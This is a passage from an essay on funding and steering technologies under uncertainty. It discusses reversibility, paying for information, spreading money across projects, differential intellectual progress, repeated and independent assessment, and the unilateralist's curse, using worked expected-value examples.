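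Greaves herself doubts that cluelessness matters as much as it seems to. Decisions about going to war, raising taxes or having children also involve weighty reasons on both sides and no agreed way to compare them, but most people still decide, using judgement they accept is partly arbitrary. She concludes that either people worry too much about cluelessness in charity, or philosophers haven't yet identified what is special about it. This is reassuring for people who have to live with such decisions, but it doesn't help them make better ones.

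### Changing the options

When the rules lead to different choices, a planner can sometimes find an option that fits all of them. The table gives the expected gain at each end of her range. The "reversible version" costs 2 instead of 1, but lets her stop early enough to reduce the harm from 10 to 2. Each study costs 2, and she backs the technology only if the study finds that it helps.

| Option | If the chance that it helps is 0.4 | If the chance is 0.8 |
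|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Back the technology now | −3 | 5 |
| Back a reversible version | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Pay for a study that is always right | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Pay for a study that is right 80 per cent of the time | −0.4 | 3.3 |
| Spread the money over ten similar technologies | −3 | 5 |

The reversible version beats both doing nothing and going ahead at every point in the range, so the planner no longer needs to know which end of the range is right. Choosing reversible options was Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma. Genus and Stirling explain that he measured reversibility by "control cost", the cost of correcting a decision that turns out to be mistaken. Where nobody can estimate this cost beforehand, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less money. He also regarded long lead times as a warning sign, and studied inflexible technologies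 such as nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

Flexible options cost more when they rely on small units, which lose the economies of scale that make large ones cheap. In the example, the reversible version is better than both alternatives only while its total cost is below 2.6. Reversibility also helps only if somebody notices the harm in time. Collingridge described a trap in energy planning he called the hedging circle. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity just in case. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand grows, and the forecast appears to have been right. A mistake like this can be hard to see even for people looking for it. Some things can't be taken back however quickly people act, such as CFCs already in the air or a published method for making a virus.

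Paying for information first works as well as reversibility when the study is perfect. A planner can spend up to 2.2 on such a study and still do better than either alternative across her whole range. If the study is right only 80 per cent of the time, she can spend at most 0.32, so a moderate loss of reliability removes most of the study's value. Delay also reduces its value. If waiting for a perfect study cuts the technology's benefit from 10 to 8, her expected gain at 0.8 falls to 3.6, and she would have done better to go ahead without it. Information is hardest to get about harms that nobody has imagined, which is where she needs it most. A study can test for harms already identified, but for the others she can only pay for broad monitoring and hope that it finds something. Some research into a danger is also dangerous itself, such as making a virus more transmissible to find out how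 transmissible it could become.

Funders often respond to uncertainty by spreading money over many technologies. This makes the results less variable, but if backing each technology loses on average, backing many of them does too. Suppose the true chance that each technology helps is 0.5, and a funder who puts everything into one gains 9 if it helps and loses 11 if it doesn't. She loses 1 on average. If she divides the same sum equally among ten independent technologies, the standard deviation of her results falls from 10 to about 3.2. But she still loses 1 on average, and her chance of ending with a loss rises from 50 to 62 per cent, because at least six of the ten now have to help for her to gain. Spreading the money may still be worthwhile because it protects her against a disastrous result from a single bad bet.

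Spreading the money also works only if the technologies fail for different reasons. Ten AI tools for finding software flaws may all depend on whether attackers or defenders use them better, which would make them closer to one bet than to ten. A funder gains more from projects that do well in opposite circumstances, like the pair that together gained 5 for certain. But to find such a pair, she has to know how the direction of each project's effect depends on the unsettled question, which is more than she needed to know to spread the money.

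### Judgement and institutions before technology

If people can't tell which technologies are protective, they might first improve their ability to tell. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon use the term *differential intellectual progress* for prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. Brian Tomasik has developed the idea with less emphasis on technology and more on cooperation, social institutions and careful reflection about values. Such work might help with dangers that nobody has identified yet, whereas a vaccine helps only against a known kind of disease.

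Bostrom's 2002 paper, as Nielsen quotes it, already described peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper as worthwhile in almost all scenarios. Nielsen also points out that differential technological development usually treats more technology as the solution to problems caused by technology, which shifts power towards the people who build it. Differential intellectual progress at least doesn't start by assuming that the solution is more technology.

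Tomasik supports the idea by imagining an altruist in 1800 who wants to do as much good as possible. This person couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet, but might have guessed that peace, reflection, wisdom and good institutions would be useful, and would have been roughly right. The example offers some evidence about acting under unawareness, but it covers only two centuries, in which familiar human needs and conflicts still determined most of what happened. It is weaker evidence about a future in which, say, machines make most decisions. Tomasik also had the benefit of hindsight and chose ideas that look good today. An altruist in 1800 might equally have thought that spreading European rule was a way to spread wisdom.

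It can also be unclear whether intellectual progress will help or harm. Better forecasting helps a government prepare for a pandemic, but it would also help an aggressor choose when to attack. A state that gets better at making decisions may use that ability for repression. In his paper, Bostrom recommended intelligence augmentation and information technology because they could make people smarter, individually and collectively, but either could also make dangerous research easier. Progress in judgement is also slow, and an AI company that expects dangerous systems within a few years can't wait for wiser institutions. Still, teaching officials to notice their own errors is less likely to cause a catastrophe than most of the technologies people call protective, so it seems a better choice than many of them when little else is known.

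### Repeated and independent judgement

Nielsen advises regularly re-examining what counts as protective, and changes in opinion are the easiest way to justify this. He suspects that Bostrom could count superintelligence as protective in 2002 partly because people then worried more about nanotechnology, whereas now they worry more about AI. If assessments follow current fears, a classification that is never revisited will soon be out of date.

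The assessors also have to be independent. Suppose each of three assessors has a 70 per cent chance of judging a technology's direction correctly. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right 78 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same study, the figure stays at 70 per cent. Genus and Stirling recall a case in which one expert had too much influence. In the 1930s Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment, produced findings that came to determine the official limit for safe exposure, and the limit was wrong. Later reviews that started from his findings would have repeated his mistake.

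Frequent reassessment has drawbacks too. Solar panels needed decades of support, and a government that reconsidered its position every year might have dropped them while they were still expensive. Reassessment also achieves little unless people can act on the result, so it works best when decisions are reversible.

### The unilateralist's curse

Independent judgement becomes dangerous when any one of the people judging can act alone. In 2016 Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten well-meaning funders each consider a harmful technology, and one grant is enough to develop it. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the technology is protective, the chance that at least one of them backs it is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. With 20 funders the chance rises to 88 per cent, because the most favourable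 assessment in the group determines whether the technology is developed.

Sandberg calls it a blessing that a protective technology needs only one willing funder, and he thinks this supports DTD and shows the value of having diverse evaluators. But the same arithmetic produces the curse when the technology is harmful. His argument therefore assumes that the direction of the technology's effect is already known, at least to the person making it.

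A planner who doesn't know the direction of an effect has to count both the chance that somebody backs a protective technology and the chance that somebody backs a harmful one. Suppose each funder has a 90 per cent chance of judging the direction correctly, whether the technology is protective or harmful, and the benefit, harm and cost are still 10, 10 and 1. Going from one funder to ten raises the chance that somebody backs a protective technology from 90 to almost 100 per cent, but it also raises the chance that somebody backs a harmful one from 10 to 65 per cent. If the technology has a 60 per cent chance of being protective, the expected gain falls from 4.4 with one funder to 2.5 with ten. If that chance is 40 per cent, the expected gain falls from 2.6 to −0.7. Ten funders acting separately do better than one only if the technology was at least 87 per cent likely to be protective before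 any of them assessed it.

The funders can do much better by pooling their judgements. If they agree to back a technology only when at least six of the ten favour it, they will back a protective one 99.8 per cent of the time and a harmful one about once in 7,000. These figures are far too optimistic, because they assume that the funders' mistakes are completely independent. The agreement also has to bind the minority, since an outvoted funder who pays for the technology anyway brings back the unilateralist's curse. Giving each funder a veto would block too many protective technologies. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to one, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it.
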